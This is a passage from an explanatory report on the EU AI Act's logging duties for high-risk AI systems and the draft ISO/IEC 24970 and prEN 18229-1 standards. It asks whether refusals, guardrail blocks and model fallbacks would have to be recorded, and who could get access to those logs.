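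Like the other duties for high-risk systems, the logging duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

Article 12 also doesn't require a log that reveals tampering. A regulator can still compare an ordinary log with backups, emails or a customer's own copy, so the Help Net Security article goes too far in arguing that a log has no value as evidence if its owner could have altered it undetected. The article's author is developing a tool that signs logs, and so has an interest in the argument.

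### The ISO/IEC standard

A forthcoming international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, will give companies more detailed guidance. It reached the final-draft stage in spring 2026 and was still unfinished in June, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards institute DIN, gives the international standard a 2026 date but still lists the European version as a final draft.

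A separate European standard, prEN 18229-1, would connect this guidance to the AI Act. Companies that followed the standard could be legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the standard was still a draft out for comment in May 2026.

The earlier draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists the outcome of a user's request as an event that can trigger a log entry. A refusal is such an outcome. But companies choose which events to log according to risk, so a company that considers refusals harmless might not record them all. The company would have to explain and justify its criteria in the system's technical documentation.

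VDE's summary of the same draft lists what logs must contain, including error codes, failed operations, retries, fallbacks, notices to the user and component identifiers. Some of this would fill gaps in Kamimura's format. A component identifier could show whether the guardrail or the model refused, and a fallback record would preserve the handover from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. But the summary doesn't list a reason for refusal, and most of the items concern errors. When the pharmacy's guardrail blocks a question as intended, no error has occurred, so the company might not have to record those details.

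The standard would also give outsiders less access than Kamimura intends. According to VDE, third parties may see the logs only if they have permission and guarantee to keep the logs secure and delete them when no longer needed. A regulator could probably meet those conditions, but the pharmacy's customer would still depend on the pharmacy to look up the refusal and tell her what it found.
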